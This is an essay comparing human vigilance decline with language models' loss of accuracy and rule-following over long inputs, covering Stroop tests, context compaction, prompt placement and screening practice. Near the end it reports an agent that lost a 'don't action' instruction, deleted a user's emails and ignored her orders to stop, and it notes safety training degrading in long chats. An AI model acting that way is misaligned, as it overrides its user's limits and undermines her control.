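Of the possible shared causes, weak executive control has the most direct evidence from models. Psychologists often measure executive control with the Stroop task, in which people see colour words printed in coloured ink and name the ink colour. If the word RED is printed in blue, the right answer is "blue", but reading is so automatic that people answer more slowly and make more mistakes.

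In 2026, Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan published a version of this test for language models in *PNAS Nexus*. The models received pictures of lists of 1 to 40 words and had to read the words or name their colours. According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, the models read the words almost perfectly. When the words and colours did not match, the models were somewhat less accurate on short lists, as people are, and their accuracy collapsed on long ones.

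*AI fails classic attention test*, a PNAS Nexus press release, reports that GPT-4o named 91 percent of the colours correctly in lists of five mismatched words, 57 percent in lists of ten and 15 percent in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24 percent at 40. In lists that combined matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones dropped almost to zero. Results were similar for the newer GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, though these also date from 2025.

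Accuracy stayed high in long lists when all the words matched their colours, but this shows little, since a model that ignored the instruction and read the words would also be right. Strings of the letter X are a better comparison, because they leave nothing to read. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, reports that accuracy on these was nearly perfect. So the models could see the colours, and failed mainly when the words gave them a competing answer. (Dolan also gives lower scores than the press release for the 40-word lists, 1 percent for GPT-4o and 10 percent for Claude.)

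The decline of language models over long inputs looks like the weakening of control that resource-control theory describes in people on watch. Luna and colleagues found that conflicting arrows disrupted people more as time went on. *Cross-Modal Conflict Increases With Time-on-Task in a Temporal Discrimination Task* reports a similar result for conflict between the senses. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) titled their study of language models *Strong Memory, Weak Control*.

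However, Patel and his colleagues present their result as a difference between people and models. The models do badly on long Stroop lists, whereas people, according to the press release, stay accurate. Naming 40 colours also takes people only about a minute, much less time than a watch in a vigilance study.

Patel argues that a model has no mechanism for a goal to block a habitual response and can only give that response less weight. This fits the attention formula, in which every weight is positive. If he is right, the model lacks this function, whereas people, according to resource-control theory, have it and lose some of it during a watch. The two declines might therefore look alike but involve different processes.

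The missing mechanism also cannot explain the effect of length by itself, because it is missing with a five-word list too. The model may be following its own earlier mistakes. Once it has written a few words instead of colours, its output contains examples of reading for it to follow, as happened when Gemma switched to an easier letter task in Hu and Lewis's experiment. In a combined list, even correct answers to the matching words look like examples of reading, which might explain why the models did worst there. Researchers could check this by correcting each answer before the model writes the next one. They could also compare accuracy at the beginning and end of each list to see whether it is lower for later words, which accuracy for the whole list can't show.

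The results also don't show that models are unable to do the task. Patel told Dolan that "we are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task", and that more training data would probably help with longer lists. Models that wrote and ran a program to identify the colours usually got everything right, although Patel regards this as avoiding the test. In one conversation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a list of ten mismatched words with no instructions. It recognised the Stroop task and tried to do it but got only seven colours right, so knowing the task was evidently not enough.

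In humans, weak executive control explains only a small part of the vigilance decrement. Luna and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the declines in control and in detection, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite another study in which executive control did not decline with time on task.

### What a model lacks, and what it keeps

How well people detect signals depends on the state of their bodies. Hemmerich and colleagues report that the time of day affects the decrement differently in morning and evening types, and that people's minds wander more when they lie down. People with damage to the right frontal part of the brain decline more than those with damage elsewhere. A language model has no level of arousal that could fall, and it can't get bored or recover with rest.

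Calling both declines "fatigue" hides a difference in how they begin. An observer usually starts a watch fresh and gets worse, whereas the models in one test by Marwah and colleagues gave the prompt little attention weight from the start of their answers because of what was already in the context. The test varied the amount of neutral filler while keeping the question and the evidence the same. With a context of 192 tokens, models gave the prompt a fair amount of attention weight. With 1,446 tokens, the weight was near zero for all 60 tokens that the models wrote, including the first.

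They also found that storing a model's numbers less precisely made its uncertainty about the next token less stable but changed its attention to the prompt little. Their fatigue index counts such changes in uncertainty as fatigue, even though the cause is how the software stores numbers.

The other main difference is that a model's input stays available. Radar operators who miss a blip may never see it again. A model that overlooks a sentence on page 40 can still use it on page 300, because every later step of the calculation includes it. (Mamba models are an exception, since they keep only a running summary.)

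By 1971, according to Klein and Feltmate, Donald Broadbent had concluded that detection declines over time when signals are brief, but not when they stay visible until someone notices them. By this rule, a person in a language model's position, with the whole record always on the screen, should show no vigilance decrement. Hemmerich and colleagues mention a study of people looking for signs of cancer in breast X-rays, in which sensitivity did not fall with time. They suggest that the high stakes may be the reason, but it could also have helped that the X-rays stayed visible while people examined them.

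The difference is smaller in software that works on a task for a long time. To keep the context short, such a program may replace older messages with a summary. The model can then no longer use an instruction left out of the summary, just as a person can't go back to a missed blip. But the instruction is lost because the program deleted text, which would also remove a passage that the model had used well.

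Sam Mao's August 2026 paper on rare tool failures uses vigilance research "as a source of hypothesis only, not as a claim of mechanism". Mao attributes the human decrement to attention and physiology, and sees no obvious counterpart to it in a model that carries nothing from one calculation to the next except the text.

The hypothesis was that models would explain failures at greater length as failures became rarer and more surprising, but would hardly respond to them below some rate. When models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations did get longer and then somewhat shorter, but the predicted sharp drop didn't occur. Even the rise and fall was uncertain, because a statistical test on 210 failures could not distinguish the curve from a flat line, and the failure rate explained less than 1 percent of the variation in length. The models' stated confidence rose from about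 53 percent at the highest failure rate to 83 percent at the lowest, but this trend was too uneven for the test to confirm a curve.

Mao's experiment also nearly produced a false match with the human research. The first version had at most 50 trials per session. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, a 50-trial session has a 99.5 percent chance of containing no failures. On a graph, the absence of failures to explain at the three rarest rates looked like the collapse the hypothesis predicted.

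The extra sessions with a guaranteed failure fixed this. To make the failure seem rare, the program added a note about the long run of earlier successes, then wrote out a series of successful calls before the failure. An observer who had sat through thousands of uneventful readings would not need a note about them, but a model's long history of success consists only of text, which Mao could write without running the trials.

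### Three experiments

No proposed common cause has been tested directly in both people and models. Three experiments could distinguish between them. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone is correct.

| Experiment | Earlier items compete for a share | Work uses up a supply | The observer learns how rare signals are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, four times as many judgments | No difference | More judgments, steeper decline | Little difference if the share of signals is the same |
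| Same items, longer delays | No difference | Longer delays, smaller decline | No difference |
| Restart halfway | Full recovery if the earlier items are gone | Recovery depends on the length of the rest | No recovery if the observer remembers the first half |

The first experiment separates the number of judgments from the amount of text. Chen and colleagues tried to do this by padding items with bland sentences, but bland sentences compete much less than real items do. A better method would use the same 800 short film reviews in two versions of the task, with eight reviews mentioning an injury at the cinema. In one version, the model says whether each review mentions an injury. In the other, it does this only for 200 marked reviews, two of which mention an injury, and writes "skip" for the rest.

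The two versions have almost the same text and almost the same share of signals among the reviews the model judges. The shorter task has a quarter as many signals, so it would need four times as many runs. For instance, 200 runs of the full task and 800 of the shorter one would each give 1,600 signals, or about 400 for each quarter of the series.

People could do a similar task on a screen, where a coloured frame shows which events to judge. The experiment's weakness is that a person or a model might judge even the items meant to be skipped.

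The second experiment varies the time between events while keeping the events the same. People could judge 1,350 events in either 45 or 90 minutes. If performance declines because they use up a mental resource that refills, they should do better in the slower version. If boredom is the cause, they should do worse. If they are only learning how rare signals are, the pace should make no difference.

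For a model, the experimenter would send the same 1,350 items either back to back or one a minute, which would take over 22 hours. The results should be the same apart from random variation in token choice. If they differed, the most likely cause would be the software, such as a company updating the model overnight.

A more interesting version would add false timestamps to the messages, covering 45 minutes in some runs and a whole night shift in others, with no real delay in either. Models learn from a lot of writing by and about tired people, so they might become less careful when the timestamps suggest it is four in the morning, though this is only a guess. If this happened, human fatigue would in a sense be a cause of the model's decline, but only because the model was imitating descriptions of it.

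The third experiment compares a human break with a fresh context. People would judge 1,000 events, and half of them would take a 12-minute break after the first 500. *Cross-Modal Conflict Increases With Time-on-Task in a Temporal Discrimination Task* used a break of this length, on the grounds that earlier studies had found about ten minutes long enough to restore performance. Models would do the second half in one of four ways:

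- in the same context, without a pause
- in the same context, after 12 minutes
- in a new context that contains only the instructions
- in a new context that also contains a note of how many signals the first half had

The new context with only the instructions should bring the model back to its starting level, because the second half is then a new series. The note is a more informative test. People returning from a break still remember that signals were rare, so they might detect signals better than before the break but remain strict about reporting them. If the note makes the model stricter from the start of the second half, then a model's criterion can also depend on what it has learned about signals. The test would need separate estimates of sensitivity, criterion and lapses, since changes in opposite directions could cancel out in the overall hit rate.

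Another version would test Posner's idea that repeated events interfere with similar ones. Experimenters can't erase a person's memory of the first half of a watch, but they can make the second half look different. After 500 events, the display could change from pale circles to dark squares, with the same kind of signal and no break. The model could switch from film reviews to hotel reviews, still looking for mentions of an injury. If interference from similar events causes both declines, the change should improve detection in both people and models, while a switch to events that look the same as before should not. A new display might also help people simply because it is new, so some of them should see a change that doesn't affect the events, such as a different background colour.

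## Where and when to give safety-critical information

Until researchers run experiments like these, writers of warnings and rules must use separate evidence for people and for models. Research on watch-keeping offers little guidance on where to put a warning in a document, because Norman Mackworth's observers were watching a clock face. This research covers how long people watch, what interrupts them, how often signals appear and what the display shows when they have to judge. A model has only its context, so choosing when to warn it means choosing where to put the warning in the text.

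### Short watches and a visible standard

The experiments on breaks and feedback support shorter watches and regular feedback, but they don't establish one watch length for every job. Airport screeners in the European Union may inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, researchers know little about how performance changes over those 20 minutes, and many airports would find longer sessions practical.

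CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Zurich research centre, describes checkpoint data in which the hit rate fell by 2 percent over the first ten minutes of heavy work and faster after that. In laboratory studies, the hit rate usually falls fastest at the start. If the checkpoint pattern is typical, screeners miss more in the last ten minutes of a 40-minute session than in the first ten, so limiting session length matters more than adding an early break.

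Other jobs seem to have different limits. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, cite research in which trained lifeguards' performance got much worse within ten minutes, and other research in which industrial process operators kept direct control for up to 45 minutes before the decline became serious.

Raja Parasuraman's experiments also give some reason to show observers the standard they are judging against, so that they don't have to remember it. For example, a gauge that inspectors check for unusually high pressure could have the normal reading printed beside it. This is an inference from laboratory tasks, and the meta-analysis by See and colleagues weakens the case for it, but printing a number costs almost nothing.

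### Inserted test signals

Some employers deal with rare signals by adding false ones. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added picture. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, note that the principle is older than airport screening, and cite a 1964 remark by Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

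Airports can use the results to score individual screeners, and there is good evidence that the scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fictional threats that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of them also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A reasonably reliable score for one screener required about 100 fictional threats, or roughly 3,450 bags, because the software added a threat to 2.9 percent of bags.

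But the study did not compare screeners who saw fictional threats with screeners who did not, so it doesn't show that the threats improve detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this in the laboratory. In one experiment, 32 students looked for a T or an O among 24 similar characters. A fifth of the 150 real displays contained a target. In one block, the researchers mixed in 50 test displays that always contained a target, which a red circle marked after the student responded. In that block, students found 75.6 percent of the targets in the real displays, compared with 68.0 percent in a block without test displays.

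False alarms did not change reliably. Becker and colleagues saw the same pattern in their earlier experiments and concluded that test displays improve discrimination and do not loosen the criterion. But false alarms were so rare in those experiments that a looser criterion would have been hard to detect. If students had a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent without the test displays, a shift in criterion that raised hits from 68.0 to 75.6 percent would raise false alarms to only about 0.9 percent, or half an extra false alarm per student.

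The eye-tracking evidence is more convincing. With test displays, students failed to look at the target in 12.5 percent of the displays that had one, compared with 17.8 percent without test displays. They looked straight at a target without recognising it about as often in both cases, although a looser criterion should have reduced these errors.

In another experiment, students who saw only one of the two targets in the test displays got no better at finding the other. Airport screeners tested only with fictional guns might therefore not get better at detecting explosives. A fourth experiment suggested that the test displays work by making a target seem more common, and that feedback alone is not enough.

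It is also unclear whether airports use enough fictional threats to get the benefit. Counting the test displays, 40 percent of the displays these students saw contained a target. There is some contrary evidence from medicine. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials did not improve sensitivity over double screening, so this finding gives clinics that already use two readers per image no reason to replace the second reader with catch trials.

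### Designing around the limit

Sharpe and Tyndall argue that employers should stop trying to train people out of the vigilance decrement. They say perfect vigilance is impossible in principle because attention rises and falls several times a second, the brain's task networks alternate with the networks active in mind-wandering, and some nerve cells need time to recover. Elite soldiers and experienced meditators can concentrate for unusually long periods, and the drug modafinil reduces the decrement, but Sharpe and Tyndall regard these as ways of managing attention within the same limits. They recommend giving routine, continuous monitoring to machines and leaving people to interpret what the machines find. For monitoring that people still have to do, Sharpe and Tyndall recommend shorter spells mixed with other work, and perhaps eye-tracking software that detects signs of a lapse and then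 warns the person or takes over.

Sharpe and Tyndall's argument has gaps. A fluctuation that repeats several times a second can't explain why detection is worse after half an hour than at the start. Training may also be worthwhile even if perfect vigilance is impossible, since raising the hit rate from 0.6 to 0.8 would halve the number of missed signals. They partly accept this in *Designing for human attention*, a version for general readers, where they write that experience brings substantial benefits. Their claim that motivation cannot overcome the limits also needs qualifying, because Esterman and colleagues found that one large stake could prevent a measurable decline for ten minutes.

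The practical conclusion holds as long as some signals will be missed, even if perfect vigilance is possible. The sensible question is then Sharpe and Tyndall's: "How do we maintain safety given inevitable attention lapses?" They report that some hospitals use software that marks cases for a second look if someone completed them at a time when lapses are likely.

When a machine takes over monitoring, a person then has to monitor the machine. If the machine is reliable, that person is waiting for a rare failure, which people do badly. Sharpe and Tyndall acknowledge that people may rely too much on the automation, and that removing people altogether would leave nobody to notice when it fails. If the machine is a language model, it may also miss more items as the series gets longer.

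### Where to put a rule in a prompt

Model developers have given different advice on placement. In 2025, Anthropic's prompting documentation recommended putting long documents at the top and the question at the end, and reported gains of up to 30 percent in its own tests. Google's guide to long inputs for its Gemini models also put the question last. OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1 recommended giving instructions both before and after a long text, or before it if they appear only once. These recommendations partly concern different things, because a question about a document is not the same as a rule that applies throughout it. The guides gave few details of the tests behind their advice, which may not hold for later models.

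A rule at the beginning of the input can affect how a model processes everything that follows. A rule at the end is close to where the model starts its answer, and many models use that part of the input well. The rule can also go in both places with little added length. With 80,000 tokens of documents, a second copy of a 50-token rule adds less than a tenth of a percent to the input.

There is little direct evidence on where to place a standing rule, because position experiments usually move a fact or a question. Even a second copy of the question had mixed results in the 2023 *Lost in the Middle* experiments, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using one as a fix. Position made no notable difference in Chroma's main test, so with newer models placement may matter less than the amount of text.

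Repeating a rule beside every item it governs lengthens the input and could backfire. For 400 reports, a 50-token rule would add 20,000 tokens. If the rule concerns gas leaks, it would also add 400 passages that mention gas leaks without reporting one. Like the hard distractors that Gao and colleagues used, these passages might make the real leaks harder to pick out. Nobody seems to have tested this for rules. Repeating the rule after every 20 reports would add only 1,000 tokens and 20 such passages.

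Rules that forbid something may need reminders most. *Governance Decay* (2026) cites research by Gamage in which instructions to leave something out lost their effect as a conversation got longer. Gamage attributed this to the dilution of attention. If that explanation is right, repeating the instructions near the end of the conversation should help, but this is only a prediction. Marwah and colleagues' chat program does something similar, but they did not report whether its answers improved.

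### Splitting a long series

Splitting a series into separate calls has better support. Most of the models that Pipal and colleagues tested did almost as well with 100 tweets at a time as with one, but the small Qwen3 models in another experiment could handle far fewer items. These results suggest starting cautiously with batches of about 10 to 20 items, then adjusting the size after a trial with the actual model and items.

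Ghorbanpour and Fraser's models flagged far too many sentences when they judged them one at a time, so the smallest batch is not always the best. Splitting the input can change a model's criterion as well as its sensitivity, so the designer has to check both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate at the chosen batch size.

The extra input from splitting depends mainly on the length of the instructions, because every call must include them. The table shows the total input for 400 reports of 200 tokens each.

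| Reports per call | Calls | Total tokens with a 50-token rule | Total tokens with 2,000 tokens of instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 80,050 | 82,000 |
| 100 | 4 | 80,200 | 88,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 81,000 | 120,000 |
| 1 | 400 | 100,000 | 880,000 |

Repeating a short rule in each of 400 calls adds very little input. With a long manual, judging one report at a time takes nearly 11 times as much input as judging them all in a single call, while batches of 20 take about one and a half times as much.

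Splitting also hides connections between items. If one report mentions a faint smell near a boiler and another, 300 reports later, mentions a pressure drop in the boiler's pipe, a model that receives them in separate calls cannot relate them. Sorting the reports by location or equipment before splitting them would keep many such pairs in one batch.

### Fresh contexts and lost instructions

A fresh context works best when it contains only what the model needs. In Chroma's test with past chats, every model did better with short extracts than with the full history. Extra reasoning before the answer improved results on both versions but did not close the gap. Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 replied to one question that the dates it needed were missing, although they were there. The extracts were close to a best case because the researchers prepared them from labelled data and adjusted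 them by hand. In ordinary use, a person or a program has to decide what to carry over, and can get it wrong.

AI agents that work for hours make this decision repeatedly. When the history gets too long, the software pauses, has a model summarise it, and replaces the history with the summary. Developers call this compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes the trigger as

ℓ ≥ αL

where ℓ is the length of the history, L is the context window and α is a chosen fraction. With a window of 200,000 tokens and an α of 0.8, compaction would start at 160,000. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both programs for writing software, rely on such summaries, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), which adds that models find it hard to produce summaries of predictable length and content as the history grows.

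Compaction removes competing text, which should help the model, but the summariser has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what the rest of the job will require. *Beyond Compaction* (2026), which proposes an alternative, points out that nobody can detect an omission by reading only the summary. Each compaction is also a full model call over a large part of the history, which uses tokens and takes several seconds.

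Compaction loses some kinds of information more often than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) forced models with million-token windows to compact at between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, and their scores on long tasks barely changed. But in records of people using coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Agents can often reread a specification from a file, while a user's "don't touch this" may exist only in the conversation. A developer who looked only at test scores would therefore miss most of the problem.

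The same research found that agents lost more rules as compactions accumulated. As a hypothetical example, if each compaction had a 95 percent chance of keeping a given rule, the rule would have only about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten compactions.

A case from February 2026 seems to be an example. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta AI, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. Yue says the agent lost her instruction during compaction. It then began deleting messages. Simon Willison reproduces her post on his weblog, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also relies on her account.

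The agent also kept going when Yue told it to stop. Compaction can't easily explain that, since these orders were new. The software may not have passed them to the model during a series of commands, but that is a guess. An agent without permission to delete messages could not have deleted them, whatever was in its context.

*Governance Decay* separates this kind of deletion from dilution, in which the rule is still in the context but has less effect. The two have different remedies, and a developer can tell which is needed by searching the text the model received for the rule. If the rule is missing, the program has to put it back after every compaction or keep it in a file that the agent rereads. If the rule is there, a shorter context or a reminder is more likely to help.

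Developers train some safeguards into the model instead of putting them in the context. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later gives an answer that goes against its safeguards. The model's weights don't change during a conversation, so the training itself remains, but the longer text makes the trained behaviour less dependable.

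In May 2026, OpenAI reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* that safe responses in its own tests on long conversations had improved by 50 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after, so a 50 percent improvement might mean a rise from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90.

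For risks that develop over several conversations, OpenAI now has a model write short notes of relevant facts, which ChatGPT can use later if there is a serious safety concern. Like compaction, this relies on a summary, but one written for a single purpose. In OpenAI's own tests, the notes improved safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and 52 percent for harm to others. An agent might plausibly keep its rules better, then, if a separate step extracted them before the general summary. These results don't test that idea, because the notes cover what users have said, not their instructions to the model.

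### Four gas leaks in 400 reports

Suppose a factory has 400 maintenance reports, each about 150 words or 200 tokens long. Four describe a gas leak: a smell near a boiler, a hissing joint, an alarm that keeps going off and a valve that won't hold pressure. The rule is that any possible leak goes to the duty engineer the same day, and nobody restarts the equipment until the engineer agrees.

A human inspector who spends one minute on each of the 400 reports needs six hours and 40 minutes. A supervisor could divide the work into 20 sessions of 20 reports with other work in between, put a card beside the screen listing the rule and the four kinds of wording, and require a yes or no for every report. The 20-minute session length is taken from airport practice, which is based on limited evidence.

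The rarity of leaks may be a greater danger than time on task. Only 1 percent of the reports describe a leak, and at most four of the 20 sessions will contain one. Jeremy Wolfe's searchers missed many targets when targets were that rare. People also look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rarer, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Time on task may matter less because each report stays on the screen until the inspector moves on, and Broadbent thought that detection did not decline for signals that remain visible.

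The supervisor could add test reports describing invented leaks. At the airport's rate, there would be 12, and about 4 percent of all the reports would then describe a leak. Becker and colleagues' first experiment, which also found a benefit, used one test display for every five real ones. At that rate, the inspector would spend another 80 minutes reading 80 extra reports, and 17.5 percent of all the reports would describe a leak. Research doesn't show how much 12 test reports would help. The test reports should include all four kinds of wording, since students improved only on the targets they had practised. The program also has to remove each test report as soon as the inspector responds, or it might send an engineer to a leak that doesn't exist.

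A program could split 400 reports into 20 calls to a language model, with 20 reports in each. Each call would contain only the rule, its reports, and the rule again, so the program would never need to summarise earlier batches. The model would have to write a verdict beside every report number. The program would keep the tally and check that all 400 numbers came back, because models sometimes skip items in long lists.

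The factory can also measure a model's performance more thoroughly than a person's. It could take 100 old leak reports and hide each in a different batch of 20, for about 410,000 tokens of input. If the model found all 100, its true miss rate for leaks of that kind would probably be under 3 percent. A person would need more than 33 hours to read the same batches, and would soon notice that every batch had a leak in it.

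Some of these choices are the same for the inspector and the model, but mostly for different reasons.

| Choice | Reason for an inspector | Reason for a model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short runs | Detection falls with time on task | Fewer reports compete, and fewer earlier verdicts influence the next | Tested in both, on other tasks |
| A fresh start between runs | Rest or a change of activity | The earlier text is gone | Tested in both, on other tasks |
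| The rule close to the reports | The inspector need not remember it | It is in the context and near the answer | Mostly inference |
| Known leaks mixed in | Leaks seem more common | They measure the miss rate | Tested in people, inference for models |
| A verdict on every report | It shows which reports got no judgment | The same | Inference |

Only the last choice has the same reason in both cases. The reasons for keeping the rule close overlap, since both the inspector and the model need the rule when they judge, but a card makes up for a person's memory, while a model with the rule in its context doesn't need to remember it. Mixing in known leaks might also have a shared reason. Small models found a larger share of harmful sentences when these were more common, so planted leaks could make a model report more readily too. If so, they would also distort the measurement, because the model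 would do worse on batches without planted leaks.

The order of the reports could matter more for the inspector. A word search for "gas", "smell" and "hiss" could put the reports most likely to describe leaks in the first session, when the inspector is fresh. Leaks would then be common in that session but rarer than before in the other 19, which the inspector might skim. No experiment described here tests that trade-off. The order of the batches makes no difference to a model that gets each batch in a separate call.

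The factory could also combine the two. Suppose, for illustration, that the model has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02. It would flag about 12 reports, of which four would usually be real leaks. The inspector would then read 12 reports instead of 400, and about a third would describe a leak instead of one in a hundred, so rarity would no longer be much of a problem. But an inspector who read only the flagged reports would never see a leak that the model missed. Reading 40 of the unflagged reports at random would give only about a one in ten chance of finding any particular missed leak, so this check could reveal a badly broken model but not reliably catch an occasional miss.

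If the factory instead gives the whole job to an agent that reads reports, orders parts and restarts machines in one long session, the second half of the rule, "Nobody restarts the equipment until the engineer agrees", is the part most likely to be lost, because compaction tends to drop instructions about what not to do. The program can attach the rule to every call. It can also refuse any restart command for that equipment until the engineer has signed off, which works even if the model has lost the rule.
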